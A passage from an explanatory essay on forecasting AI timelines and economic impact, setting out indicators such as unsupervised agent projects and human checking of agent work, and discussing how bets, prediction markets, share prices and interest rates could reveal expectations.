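| What to watch | Favours short timelines or a short lag | Favours slower change |
|---|---|---|
| New paid projects of at least 40 hours that agents complete unsupervised | Clients accept 80% by the end of 2027 (short timelines) | Clients accept under half at the end of 2028 (slower capability) |
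| Learning on the job | By the end of 2027, an agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with no new model (short timelines) | No agent has done this by the end of 2029 (slower capability) |
| Research staff at leading AI companies | Numbers fall by a fifth in a year while models improve as fast as before (short timelines) | Companies still need more researchers to keep up the pace in 2029 (slower capability) |
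| Agents' work that people still check | Under 10% in accounts offices by 2029, with no rise in losses (short lag) | Over half in 2030 (long lag) |
| Large firms that run a whole function, such as paying invoices, for a year without staff | 10% by 2029 (short lag) | Under 1% in 2030 (long lag) |
| Output that reaches customers | By 2028, software releases grow at least half as fast as coding activity (short lag) | Releases still grow about a sixth as fast (long lag) |
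| Humanoid robots in paid work | 1 million by the end of 2030, with at least 20 per supervisor (fast physical automation) | Under 500,000 (slow physical automation) |

The projects have to be new because developers may train their models on old ones. The threshold for learning comes from the *State of AI Report*, and the figure of a sixth comes from Demirer and colleagues' study of software development. If companies made 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would have made about 1.6 million by the end of 2030. If production grew by 38% a year instead, the total would be about 530,000.

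Several of these measures can mislead. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Newman's proposal to track the share of real software problems that AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cotra points out that once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will use it for every problem of that kind, so the problems still open will be the ones it can't solve. The share could then stay flat while AI improved. A decline in checking could also mean that managers got careless, so that measure needs to include losses. Staff growth at an AI company is weak evidence against short timelines, because AI may make each extra researcher more valuable until it can replace them all.

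Cotra suggests another sign would be AI companies starting to let AI lead teams, decide what to buy and move large amounts of money, though outsiders would need access to see this. Narayanan says it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. This sign would be particularly informative because such decisions are hard to grade automatically and mistakes are expensive.

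The rows are most useful when read together. If agents complete long projects but firms still check everything they do, that supports the slow-deployment view. If agents can't complete the projects, slow adoption fits both views, because firms have nothing capable enough to adopt. Newman similarly argues that slow adoption caused by regulation or vested interests isn't evidence that AI is progressing slowly. But if ordinary inertia is enough to stop firms using AI, it may not yet be flexible enough to fit in as a new employee would.

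Narayanan also thinks that forecasters rely too heavily on narrow yes-or-no questions. He would rather have each side make a set of predictions and then judge which view matches events better. This would capture more of the disagreement, but it would also give people more room to interpret the results in their own favour. Writing down the thresholds and naming neutral judges beforehand would reduce that problem.

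### Bets and market prices

To bet, both sides must agree on terms, which is often more useful than finding out who wins. Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 makes three to one fair odds for a bet on it. For a bet that AI will do half of knowledge work by the end of 2030, the 6% minimum implies odds of up to 15 to one. He could turn down the knowledge-work bet at three to one without contradicting his AGI forecast.

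A bet on unemployment alone could pay out because of an ordinary recession. A better bet would pay out only if GDP had risen well above its earlier peak while the number of accounts clerks was still, say, 30% lower than it was then. That wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, but it would rule out a simple fall in demand across the economy.

People who expect AI to kill everyone, or to make money nearly worthless, have little reason to accept a normal bet, since winning would gain them nothing. A sceptic can solve this by paying them now and collecting a larger sum later if the world is still normal. The bet is then a loan, and its terms depend partly on how badly the borrower wants cash and whether the lender trusts them to repay it.

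Long delays distort prediction markets too. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI replaces most accounts clerks by a date nine years away. The market pays no interest on deposits, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, or 55% over the nine years. Even someone certain that replacement won't happen would therefore pay at most 64 cents for a "no" contract, which pays $1 if they're right. The "yes" price could then stay at 36 cents even if every trader thought replacement impossible. The distortion is much smaller for events a few months away, and markets can largely avoid it by paying interest on deposits.

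Share prices depend on profits, which can come from helping workers or from replacing them. An AI company could earn $100 billion a year by charging employers $10,000 for each of ten million clerks who keep their jobs, or $50,000 for each of two million it replaces. If competition passes most of the benefit to customers, AI could transform office work without making its developers especially profitable.

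A reader may learn more about explosive growth from long-term interest rates. If investors expected to be far richer in the 2030s, they would have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which should push up inflation-adjusted interest rates. Low rates would suggest that investors don't expect this. But government borrowing and spending on data centres also affect rates, and AI could replace most accounts clerks without making the economy grow much faster.
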